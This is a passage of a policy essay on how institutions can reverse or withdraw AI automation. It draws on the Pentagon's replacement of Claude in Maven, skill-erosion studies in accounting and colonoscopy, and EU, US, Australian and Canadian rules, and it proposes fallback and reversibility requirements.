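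Saunders estimated the time for a single system, not for the whole department. If every replacement had needed at least 12 months, the Pentagon would not have finished any by September. Either he was too pessimistic or the Pentagon shortened the process. A shorter process would be good news for other institutions if the Pentagon cut paperwork, but not if it cut testing. Michael also did not say what his 90% was a percentage of, so the remaining 10% could have included the hardest systems.

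The available accounts are vague about when Maven stopped using Claude. Sources told Reuters that the military was still using it after the blacklisting, and on 13 March Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Mathews that the company was "still in the middle of all this". In September, Michael said only that the move in Maven had ended "months ago". Palantir may therefore have needed a few weeks or most of the phase-out, which leaves it unclear how hard Claude was to replace.

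Several things made this replacement easier than most. The order came from the top of the department. Rival suppliers had comparable models ready, and OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of Hegseth's order. Palantir, which had to rebuild parts of Maven, could not easily refuse because it holds Maven-related contracts potentially worth more than $1 billion. A benefits office with one specialist supplier and a small budget would have none of these advantages.

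Some staff tried to wait out the order. One technologist described colleagues "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of a federal agency planned to delay, hoping for a settlement, and contractors debated whether to remove Claude in a way they could quickly reverse. Preserving the ability to restore Claude was reasonable while the dispute might still end, but it also slowed work on a replacement. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

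Michael called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on one model, since its supplier might have fallen behind the competition. That reason would apply even without a dispute. Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models, as the replacements. With several approved models, the Pentagon can drop one without waiting for another to pass its security checks.

### What "no operational impact" leaves out

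Sankar made his claim on the CBS programme *Face the Nation*, as Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. He may have meant that the change did not interrupt any military operation. That could be true even if the change caused considerable expense and inconvenience out of public view.

According to Air Force Times, Maven contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Palantir had to rebuild some of them for another model. Other developers expected to lose agents they had made for sifting through large amounts of data. One official called the whole change wasteful, although a more senior official thought developers should not have relied on a single tool.

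Opinions of the replacements varied too. An IT contractor complained early on that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Michael reported in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Both may have been right, because the models changed in the meantime, but neither comparison measured errors.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the model was simple, but everything around it was difficult. Another official, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent that 20 minutes with it achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, where staff could not build agents or connect AI to their inboxes. The gap therefore depended heavily on how the Pentagon had set up the platform, and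 swapping models would not close it.

### Learning a new model's mistakes

People who use a model for months learn where it tends to go wrong, including which requests to reword and which answers to read twice, usually without writing this down. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, worries that staff are slightly more likely to trust a machine too much early in a switch. They keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones.

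The same thing could happen in the invented benefits office. Suppose its caseworkers have learned that the AI system often misreads foreign payslips. They have time to check 2,400 decisions a year, so they choose claims with foreign payslips. The system gets one in ten of these wrong, and the caseworkers find 240 mistakes. The office then changes supplier. The new system gets one in 100 of those claims wrong, but it misjudges one in ten claims from parents who share custody. If the caseworkers keep checking claims with foreign payslips, they will find 24 mistakes and may conclude that the new system is ten times better.

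Replacing a supplier can therefore remove unwritten checks even when all the staff stay. The office could reduce the problem by checking a random sample for the first few months and rerunning old claims that caseworkers have already decided correctly. Kahn does not measure how much more people trust a new model or how long the effect lasts, so her warning is a reason to run such checks, not evidence that the Pentagon's staff missed more errors.

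### Why the planning did not go back to people

Sankar also said that planning 1,000 military strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person using AI can now do it in four hours. If the 50 people each worked ten eight-hour days, the planning used to take 4,000 hours of work.

Sankar gave this figure in October, after the Pentagon had replaced Claude with other companies' models without calling back the 50 planners. The figure comes from a company that sells the software, and it measures speed, not whether the plans are as good. But even if he exaggerated the saving tenfold, the job would take 40 hours instead of 4,000.

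To plan 1,000 strikes every day by the old method, the military would need 14 teams of 50 working at any time, or 700 people without days off, because each day's plan would take one team two weeks. In practice, a military that returned to human planning would have to plan far fewer strikes. Some critics of the Iran campaign would welcome that, because people would have more time to check each target. For commanders who have built their plans around the faster pace, it would be a large part of the downside of reversal.

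The older tools may also be gone. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. If the military has shut those systems down, planners who stopped using Maven would need new software as well as retraining.

A few tasks went back to people. One official told Reuters that staff were sometimes using Microsoft Excel instead of Claude to search large datasets by hand. They could do this because they still had the data and knew what they were looking for. This was a stopgap for particular tasks and does not show that the military could have run the whole campaign without AI.

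Anthropic and Palantir were still working together in November, according to *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). If the Pentagon ever lifts the ban, Palantir will probably have people who know how to use Claude, but no comparable group of companies is keeping up the skills of 50-person planning teams.

### An accounting firm that gave up its software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a firm where people had to take back work that had been automated. AccComp (a pseudonym) is an IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees that also does accounting for other companies. Its accountants had used specialised software to manage *fixed assets*, such as buildings, vehicles and machines, which a company keeps for years.

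Depreciation spreads the cost of such an asset over its useful life. In Finland, the amount a company depreciates in its accounts can differ from the amount in its tax return. Suppose a company writes off €20,000 of a machine's value in its accounts one year but uses only €15,000 for tax. The company keeps the other €5,000 "on the shelf" to deduct in a later year, and someone has to track it. If nobody does, the differences add up until the accounts no longer match the tax records, and the cause becomes hard to trace.

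The software did this tracking. An accountant entered an asset's details, and the program calculated both amounts and filled in a copy of the tax office's form. It also explained unusual items that the tax office was likely to ask about. The supplier updated the software whenever the law changed, and neither auditors nor the tax office complained about its reports.

In 2015, AccComp replaced this program and its general accounting system with a single new system. Managers wanted simpler, more uniform software and had no particular wish to return work to people. But the new system did not manage fixed assets automatically, so the accountants had to do much of the work in spreadsheets.

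Before the change, the accountants told managers which features they wanted. Managers did not act on some of the requests, and the accountants could not ask for functions they did not know about. One accountant said, "You do not always realize what the old system did automatically."

One missing function was the allocation of depreciation differences to individual assets. The accountants had heard that the new system would leave out a "luxury feature", but did not know that this was it. Nobody made the allocations, and nobody noticed until months later, or a year later by one accountant's recollection, when the figures in balance sheets did not match. By then two years of allocations were missing. Clients wanted to know how they could trust the firm's other figures.

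A similar omission could easily happen in the benefits office. Suppose its AI system decides claims and also notifies the housing agency when a claimant's rent support should change. Someone added this step after the redesign, so it isn't in the caseworkers' old manual. If 2% of claims need a notice, caseworkers who take the work back would miss 200 notices a month. If the office discovers this after a year, it will have to contact 2,400 households, even if its caseworkers decided every claim correctly. The earlier calculation of reversal cost included hiring, training and delay, but not steps that nobody knows are missing.

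### How the accountants recovered

The accountants taught themselves the rules from books, regulations and the old program's manual. They could still open the old program to look at past clients' records, so they copied its completed tax form into Excel and worked backwards from the results to the method. They then compared their new calculations with the old ones. They solved the simpler cases this way.

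For harder cases, the accountants met to work out solutions together and wrote manuals for colleagues. AccComp ran workshops and sent staff on courses at the chamber of commerce. It also paid the old program's supplier for advice, and the supplier's consultants traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports.

The work took up much more of the accountants' time. One accountant, who had mainly done basic accounting and a little fixed-asset work, now spent most of the day on fixed assets and disliked the change. The accounting team's manager was deeply frustrated by the decision to drop the program, but thought the team had regained valuable knowledge and would be more likely to notice if software produced a wrong figure in future.

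AccComp recovered partly because much of the old arrangement was still available. The former supplier was willing to sell advice, past results were still on a computer, and the rules the software followed were public law. An office that rents a language model might have its old decisions but no way to run the model again, and comparing those decisions might not reveal a consistent method. Before giving up the model, the office could at least ask staff to list everything the model does and then decide some claims without it.

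The evidence comes from very few people. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conducted 18 interviews with 16 people for the 2018 paper, but only two accountants and their manager had used both systems. The three relied on memory, and nobody had tested their skills before the software arrived. One of the accountants had never managed fixed assets by hand, so this person never had the skill to lose. An institution can have the same problem with staff hired after a redesign, however well it retrains longer-serving staff.

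The case is still strong evidence that people can lose track of what software does for them, because the missing allocations were an error that clients noticed, not just an impression reported in an interview. How often this happens elsewhere is unknown, because organisations rarely remove working automation without replacing it and may not want researchers to watch when they do.

### Why nobody noticed the loss of skill

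*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a longer study of AccComp, explains how the accountants' knowledge declined. It includes follow-up interviews that bring the total to 25, but it does not independently confirm the first study because it covers the same firm. It gives the period of the software's use as seven years, from 2008 to 2015, while the 2018 paper gives it as "over a decade".

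The later study identifies three habits that kept the accountants competent: following each step of the work, keeping up with changes in the law, and checking the results before sending them to the tax office. Reliable software made all three seem unnecessary. The accountants stopped thinking about the steps, paid little attention in training sessions, and submitted reports largely on trust. When the tax office had questions, one accountant copied the program's suggested answers.

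Each of these changes made the next more likely. As the accountants forgot how to do the work, doing it by hand became harder, which gave them more reason to rely on the software. Because the results were good, managers saw little need to insist on practice. They had made one person responsible for keeping up with new rules and passing them on to the others. When that person left after the firm dropped the software, the team lost most of its remaining expertise.

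The software had a help function that explained how it processed each asset, but the accountants hardly used it. They had no reason to while the results were right. This complicates proposals that rely on explanations to keep people in control, because explanations only help people who have a reason to read them. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that managers might need to make staff use such functions.

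Other researchers have found less reason to worry. The 2018 paper cites a study by Sayed in which ERP software did not reduce employees' skills, and work by Orellana in which people knew less about the task but more about the system. Knowing the system well helps while it is running, but AccComp's accountants needed to know the task when their system stopped.

By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. AccComp then began to automate some of the repetitive work again, this time with more effort to spread knowledge across the team. It had never intended to keep the work manual. Its accounting manager said in the 2018 study that profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that "automation is the way to go". People can therefore relearn a job when an institution returns to manual work, but the return may not last because it costs too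 much.

### Measuring skill loss in doctors

Colonoscopy offers a more direct measurement, because doctors record what they find. They look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined what happened at four Polish centres when doctors who had begun using such software worked without it.

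The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of six percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Critics pointed out that this was not a randomised comparison between doctors who had used AI and doctors who had not. The patients in the two periods could have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. The centres also became much busier, performing 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if their skills had not changed. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose an ability.

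In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in about 25% of patients, which was also lower than the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. This strengthens these doubts, because previous trials had mostly found that such software raises detection. Something else may therefore have lowered detection in the second period both with and without the software, although a loss of concentration among the doctors could also have done this.

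The study suggests that skill can decline quickly but does not prove it. The doctors were alternating between procedures with and without AI, and the researchers did not withdraw the software altogether to see whether detection recovered, so the results don't directly measure a return to human work. For an institution planning a fallback, the speed of recovery matters as much as the size of the initial drop. A few days of supervised practice might be enough if performance returns to normal within a week, but if recovery takes a year, the institution would need people who never stop practising.

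### Hospitals without their computers

When their electronic records stop working, hospitals go back to paper forms, phone calls and printed lists until the system returns. Most hospitals have *downtime procedures* because they expect outages, even though they can't predict when one will happen. An institution that withdrew an AI system would need a more extensive fallback of the same kind.

Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, searched more than 80,000 patient safety reports and found 76 that explicitly involved an outage of electronic health records. Nearly half concerned laboratory orders and results. Typical problems included mixing up patients and failing to pass on clinical information. In 46% of the reports, staff had not followed the downtime procedures or had none to follow. Only 28% described staff following the procedures successfully.

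These percentages don't measure how often downtime procedures fail, because staff file incident reports when something goes wrong and outages they handled well are largely missing from the data. Hospitals also vary in what they report. But the incidents show where written procedures can fail. For example, a procedure may tell a nurse to send a blood sample with a paper label when the laboratory needs a barcode to match the result to the patient.

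Hospitals also have an advantage over the redesigned benefits office. When they lose their records system for hours or days, the same doctors and nurses are still there treating the same patients, and many have used paper before. The office would have the manual but only 12 of the 60 people who once knew how to use it. A good record in short outages would therefore be weak evidence that an institution could manage a permanent return to human work.

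Short, regular drills could expose some of these problems. If the benefits office switched off its AI system for one day a month, its 12 caseworkers could process ordinary claims using only the manual. At 45 minutes per claim, they could decide about 100 claims in a six-and-a-quarter-hour day. They would discover missing forms and forgotten steps. They would also see that the office has too few caseworkers to work manually, since 100 claims is only about a fifth of what arrives on a working day, but the drills wouldn't fix that shortage.

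### Firms that brought staff back

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It admitted that it had not adequately considered everything relevant before deciding that it did not need the jobs, and let the affected staff stay, move to another role or leave.

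The union had an interest in saving the jobs, but the bank's admission supports the union's account. The reversal was quick because the bank changed its mind within weeks, when it could still offer the same people their jobs. After five years, the benefits office would have to find and train new staff. The bank did not have to remove the voice bot to restore the jobs. The case also shows the value of having someone outside management who can challenge a claim about what the software has achieved.

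In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting remote customer service agents so that customers could always reach a person.

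Klarna kept the assistant and continued to expand its use, although many news reports treated the hiring as a company abandoning AI. It was hiring people only for conversations that the assistant handled badly. By November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700. Both numbers come from the company, which has promoted its use of AI to investors, so they are better evidence that the assistant's workload grew than of its exact size.

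Klarna could also find staff more easily than many institutions. Outside companies had employed most of its customer service agents, and answering questions about a payment takes less training than deciding a benefit claim. Even so, Klarna restored only the part of the human service that customers missed most. That was probably sensible, but if the AI assistant suddenly became unavailable, the people Klarna had hired would have to handle a workload that requires hundreds more agents.

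## What existing rules require

Klarna decided for itself how many people to bring back. Many institutions must also follow laws or official standards on correcting or reversing their use of AI. Most of these rules help someone correct a single decision or help an institution change supplier. A few require an institution to stop a faulty system or plan for an outage. None of the nine rules in the table explicitly requires an institution to keep enough trained people to take back automated work permanently.

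| What the rule mainly secures | Rule | Who it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a decision | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Correcting a decision | EU Platform Work Directive | Platforms such as delivery apps | Four of 27 countries met the December 2026 deadline |
| Changing supplier | EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Has applied since January 2025 |
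| Changing supplier | EU Data Act | Providers of cloud services | Has applied since September 2025 |
| Changing supplier | US memorandum M-25-22 | Federal agencies that buy AI | Covers purchases begun since autumn 2025 |
| Stopping a system | US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies that use AI | Safeguards were due by April 2026 |
| Stopping a system | Australia's AI technical standard | Government agencies | Published in 2025 |
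| Stopping a system | US NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that chooses to use it | Voluntary, published in 2023 |
| Working through an outage | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | In force since 2019, with later amendments |

### The power to override an AI system

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. If the invented benefits office were in the EU, its AI system would be high-risk.

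The amended EU law, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The people responsible for oversight must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, decide not to use the system in a particular case, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

A caseworker in the benefits office could use these powers to overturn a wrong refusal. The stop button would help less, because even if the software halted safely, without losing data or sending out half-finished decisions, there might be nobody to decide 9,000 claims a month.

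The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. They must also suspend a system if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. But *Article 26* preserves an organisation's "freedom to organise its own resources" in arranging this oversight. The benefits office could probably comply by training some of its 12 caseworkers to override the system, without having anyone who could take over the other 108,000 claims.

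Under the AI Act, users must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it. If the office kept them for only six months and took three years to find the back pay mistake, the logs would cover only about 540 of the 3,240 wrong decisions. The office would have to find the rest in its claim files, which other laws would probably require a public office to keep.

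### Why the AI Act's duties may come too late

The EU originally meant these duties to begin in August 2026 for systems like the one in the benefits office. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their systems for supervising and certifying AI. No organisation has had to comply yet, so nobody can judge how well the duties work.

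The duties apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the new start date, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the benefits office redesigned its work in January 2026, that deadline would fall in the fifth year after the redesign. On the earlier assumptions, only 6 of the 48 caseworkers it let go would still be willing to return by then.

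A private employer that already uses AI to screen job applicants may never have to comply with the new rules if it doesn't significantly change the system's design. This exemption spares firms the cost of rebuilding working systems, but it also gives them a reason to avoid major improvements that would bring those systems under the rules.

The 2026 regulation also weakened a duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Even the stronger duty would not have prepared staff to take the work back from AI. AccComp's accountants, for example, knew how to operate their old program but had to relearn the accounting.

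### Human review of platform work

The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as food delivery and ride-hailing firms. It is more explicit about staffing than the AI Act. Platforms must provide "sufficient human resources" to oversee automated decisions, and the people who do this must have the training and authority to override those decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or punish them for doing their job.

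Under the directive, only a human being may restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask the platform to review this and other important decisions, and it must reply within two weeks. If a decision infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if it cannot. The correction is due within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision". If this is read literally, a courier who complained on day 10 could receive a lawful reply on day 24, ten days after the correction was due.

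Platforms must evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. If a platform finds a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of workers' rights, it must act to prevent a repeat, including by no longer using the system if appropriate.

Even on a generous reading, "sufficient human resources" would not give a platform nearly enough staff to dispatch orders by hand. A hypothetical delivery platform might handle a million orders and consider suspending 2,000 couriers each week. If each suspension takes 30 minutes to review, the platform needs about 29 reviewers working 35 hours a week. Assigning the orders by hand, at one minute each, would take about 476 dispatchers working the same hours. The directive could therefore protect couriers well from unfair suspensions even if the platform kept no dispatchers.

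EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*): Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden already met some of the requirements.

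On the day of the deadline, a senior EU commissioner urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a courier generally cannot enforce it against a private company until national law includes it. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps and warns that late countries risk fines.

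Platforms that breach the directive's rules on automated decisions will also face fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, the same maximum as in EU data protection law. Most of the national laws are missing, so it is too early to know whether regulators will impose such large fines.

### Exit plans for banks

Financial firms have the most detailed duties to prepare for losing a supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires them to withstand and recover from computer failures. The act covers firms such as banks, insurers and investment companies, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, so it would not protect the benefits office.

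A firm must have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a "critical or important" function, and must be able to leave the service without disrupting its business. The rule, as reposted by Springlex (2022), covers a supplier's failure, a decline in its service and the end of the contract. According to extracts published by Unified Compliance, the firm must document its exit plans and ensure they are "sufficiently tested". The extracts also mention a transition period in which the old supplier keeps the service running.

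An exit plan is much more useful if the bank has tested it. A rehearsal might reveal that the bank's software performs a step nobody had listed. AccComp discovered such a step only after it had switched. The transition period would also keep the bank's service from stopping suddenly.

But DORA lets a firm plan to move its service to another supplier or bring it in-house, which for an AI service can mean running the software on the firm's own computers. Suppose a bank uses AI to check payments for fraud. It could comply by proving that another supplier's model can take over within a month, even if everyone who once checked payments by hand has left. That plan would fail if the second model had the same weakness as the first. The bank may name human checkers as its fallback, but DORA does not require it to.

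If one of the most important suppliers withholds information or resists an inspection, regulators can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, that is up to €1 million a day, or roughly €180 million in all. Suppliers can decline to follow regulators' recommendations if they give reasons. In serious cases, authorities may require banks to end their contracts with a supplier, so a bank could need its exit plan even if it was happy with the service.

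Supervisors have evidence that some banks are not ready. ECB Banking Supervision (2025), the part of the European Central Bank that supervises large banks, warned that banks relying heavily on critical suppliers from outside the EU could be vulnerable if geopolitical tensions disrupted those suppliers' services. It plans to follow up with banks that have "material shortcomings" in technology outsourcing and to examine how well banks could cope with losing cloud services, according to a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions. Neither document gives the number of banks with inadequate exit plans, and a plan that satisfied the supervisors could still depend entirely on software.

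### Switching rights for other institutions

The EU Data Act gives cloud customers in every sector a right to switch provider, and many institutions rent their AI through the cloud. As adopted in 2023, the act limits the notice period to two months. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, but can take up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer can also extend the transition once. From 12 January 2027, the act bans switching charges.

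For the benefits office, notice and transition would normally take about three months in total, the same as the fastest restaffing in the earlier example. If the office wanted to return to human work, it could use its right to extend the transition to keep the AI system running while new caseworkers trained. However, the act only helps an office take away its data and other digital material. A provider can keep trade secrets about how its service works, and ending a contract on good terms doesn't make former caseworkers available.

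In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-22, which tells agencies to guard against dependence on one supplier when they buy AI. They can do this, for example, through contract terms on moving data and models and on passing knowledge from the supplier to the agency. The terms on passing knowledge could do more for human work than the Data Act does. AccComp had to pay its former supplier's consultants to explain what the old program had done, and an agency with good contract terms might receive that explanation before it leaves its supplier.

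An agency can follow M-25-22 by collecting everything the next supplier's engineers need, without teaching its own staff to do the task. The memorandum also exempts national security systems, so it did not prepare the Pentagon to remove Claude from its classified networks.

### Orders to stop using a system

OMB's companion memorandum on how agencies use AI, M-25-21, requires safeguards such as testing and human oversight for *high-impact* AI, meaning AI that serves as a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that lacks these safeguards, unless the agency grants a waiver.

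*Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Maslin, 2025) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would apply this rule. The agency's chief AI officer can order any non-compliant system "terminated or taken offline". Robodebt's critics inside the welfare department lacked this kind of authority. The plan does not cover who would do the system's work afterwards.

That omission probably mattered little at the EPA in 2025. The agency had rated its use of AI at two out of five in 2022 and released its first internal chat tool in May 2025. Where staff still do the work and use AI to help, an official can switch off a tool without causing much of a backlog, but switching off the AI at the redesigned benefits office would leave nine in ten claims undecided.

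Under M-25-21, an agency may waive a safeguard if applying it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. This makes sense in an emergency, since stopping payments to thousands of households could do more harm than using an incompletely tested system. But it also means an agency's case for a waiver grows stronger as the agency loses the ability to work without the system. To keep waivers rare, an agency would have to preserve another way of doing the work. As of October 2025, the EPA had not yet written its waiver process.

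Regulators can also remove an AI system that an institution uses. The EU's 2026 regulation describes cases in which its AI Office, which supervises certain AI systems, may have one withdrawn or recalled from the market. Organisations using that system could then lose it on the regulator's timetable, even if they had done nothing wrong.

### Going back to an earlier version

Software engineers use *rollback* to mean restoring an earlier version of a program after an update goes wrong. Under *Statement 36* of Australia's AI technical standard, government agencies "should" be able to return to the "last stable version" of an AI system. They should make this automatic for critical failures they defined beforehand, and have people decide what to do about other failures.

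Rollback returns an office to an earlier version of its AI system rather than to human staff. It can work very well for a new fault. If an update made the benefits office's system refuse far more claims than usual, an automatic rollback could restore the old version within minutes. It would not help with a fault present from the start, such as the mistaken instruction about back pay, because the earlier versions would have it too.

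Agencies can return to human work more easily while they are first introducing a system. *Statement 35* requires them to phase in new systems and record why they are making each change. It suggests dividing cases between the old and new versions to catch problems before full deployment. If the old version is a team of caseworkers, they stay in practice during the phase-in, and the agency can return to human work by sending them all the cases again. Once the phase-in ends, neither statement requires the agency to keep the team.

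The Australian standard makes decommissioning a separate stage at the end of a system's life. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to assign responsibility for disengaging systems that do not perform as intended, and to phase systems out safely. Organisations need this advice to avoid losing data or leaving a faulty program connected to other systems. But someone who is excellent at shutting a system down safely may never have done the work it does, such as deciding claims.

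### Canada's contingency plans

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closest to requiring a fallback. Federal departments must rate each automated system from level I to IV by its likely effects on people. At levels III and IV, they need a contingency plan or a backup system in case the automated one becomes unavailable, and a person must make the final decision in each case.

Requiring a human decision keeps some staff working on cases, but not necessarily enough to manage without the software. If approving a claim prepared by AI takes 10 minutes, the benefits office would need only 14 caseworkers to approve all its claims, compared with 60 before the redesign. Fourteen people who see every claim would be much better able to rebuild the office than 12 who see only the hard ones, provided they do more than approve what the software proposes.

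The levels depend partly on how easily someone can reverse the effects of a decision, which may have little to do with how easily the department can reverse its redesign. For example, a system that issues parking permits might rate level I and need no contingency plan, because a wrongly refused permit does little harm and takes minutes to correct. The permit office could let all its staff go, discard the manual and still follow this part of the directive, but it would then have nobody to issue permits if it lost the software.

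Even at the higher levels, a department could plan only for short outages. If the benefits office plans to hold claims until the AI system returns, a two-day outage leaves about 960 claims waiting, which the system can probably clear soon after it restarts. That plan would not work if a court banned the system. A backup copy of the software would not help either, because the order would presumably cover it too.

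## What a reversibility requirement would contain and cost

Existing rules would let the benefits office stop employing most of the people who could take over the AI system's work. A reversibility requirement would make the office keep a *fallback*, meaning the people, procedures and records it needs to do the work if it has to withdraw the system. The office would also have to prove regularly that the fallback works.

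Proof matters because a fallback can easily exist only on paper. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a proposal for financial firms, calls a fallback "fictional" if the firm has closed the manual process or let it deteriorate. *AI Debris* (2026) calls the loss of human skill and judgement that removing the software does not undo "capability debris". Each part of the requirement therefore needs a test that an office with a fictional fallback would fail.

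### Recording the work before it changes

The office would start by recording how its 60 caseworkers decide claims and who informally catches which mistakes. Interviews alone would miss much of this, so for a few weeks observers could note each time a caseworker phones a claimant, consults a colleague or sets a claim aside, and whether the decision changed as a result. If caseworkers phone about one claim in 300 and a quarter of the calls uncover a mistake, the calls lead to 100 corrections a year, and the designers of the new process know they have to replace that check.

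An office in a hurry could submit a process map copied from its old manual. To catch this, a tester could pick 50 recent claims at random and compare the map with the full history of each one. Phone calls that appear in the files but not on the map would show that the office had not mapped its current process.

The same information can help an institution decide whether to redesign a job at all. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), who work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, propose a protocol for this decision in *When Not to Automate*. Under the protocol, automating a job must first have an expected net benefit of at least 15%. The company then scores four risks from 0 to 1.

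| Risk | What happens at a score of 0.7 or more |
|---|---|
| Loss of tacit knowledge | People keep the job |
| Loss of resilience | People keep the job |
| Exposure to regulation | AI does the job and a person supervises |
| Loss of public trust | A person decides with help from AI |

A job that passes all four tests still gets a human supervisor if its weighted average is 0.6 or more. In the paper's invented examples, AI takes over invoice entry, but people keep the job of sorting incidents by urgency because its resilience risk is 0.82.

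The form behind these scores has 40 fields, including the months needed to train someone, the longest stoppage the company could tolerate and the cost of reversal, so it is a useful list of what to record. But the field for a manual backup takes only a yes or no, and an office with an old manual and no staff might answer yes. The protocol also counts reversal costs only up to €500,000, so the benefits office would get the same score whether a return cost €1.02 million or €3.21 million.

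Nobody has published a test of the protocol against real decisions. Its weights and thresholds come from discussions inside the lab, and Rodríguez Arias and colleagues warn that a company could adjust them to justify a decision it had already made on cost. They want someone to sign and date every change. That would expose altered weights or thresholds but not flattering answers on the form, so a second assessor should fill in the form without seeing the first assessor's answers.

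### Running the old and new arrangements side by side

The office would then spend a month on a parallel run, in which the AI system's answers do not yet take effect. Keeping the 48 departing caseworkers for that month would cost €240,000, assuming each costs €60,000 a year (a €50,000 salary plus training, equipment and space). A month may miss seasonal work or the yearly change in benefit rates, so the office could continue the parallel run on a small share of claims for the rest of the year.

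The comparison is worthless if caseworkers see the AI's answer first. *The Institutional Window* (2026), a paper on preserving human skill, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on people reading medical images. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when an AI suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

Near-perfect agreement should therefore make a tester suspicious. If caseworkers and the AI system each get 3% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, independently of each other, they will disagree on about 5.8% of claims, or more than 500 of the 9,000 the system decides in a month. An office that reports only ten disagreements has probably shown caseworkers the AI's answers or left out the difficult claims. The tester could compare the time each caseworker recorded a decision with the time anyone first opened the AI's decision.

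### Deciding in advance when to turn back

An AI system can get steadily worse while still answering on time, so an alarm that detects only stoppages won't go off. Shelby wants firms to define in advance "how bad is too bad". The benefits office might commit to acting if caseworkers find errors in more than 5% of the AI decisions they sample in a quarter, if the supplier changes the model without notice, or if a court finds a group of decisions unlawful.

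The threshold has to allow for chance. Suppose caseworkers check 1,500 decisions a quarter and the true error rate is 3%. They will find 45 errors on average, and usually between 32 and 58. Chance alone would push the measured rate above a 3.5% threshold about once every two years, but almost never above a 5% threshold.

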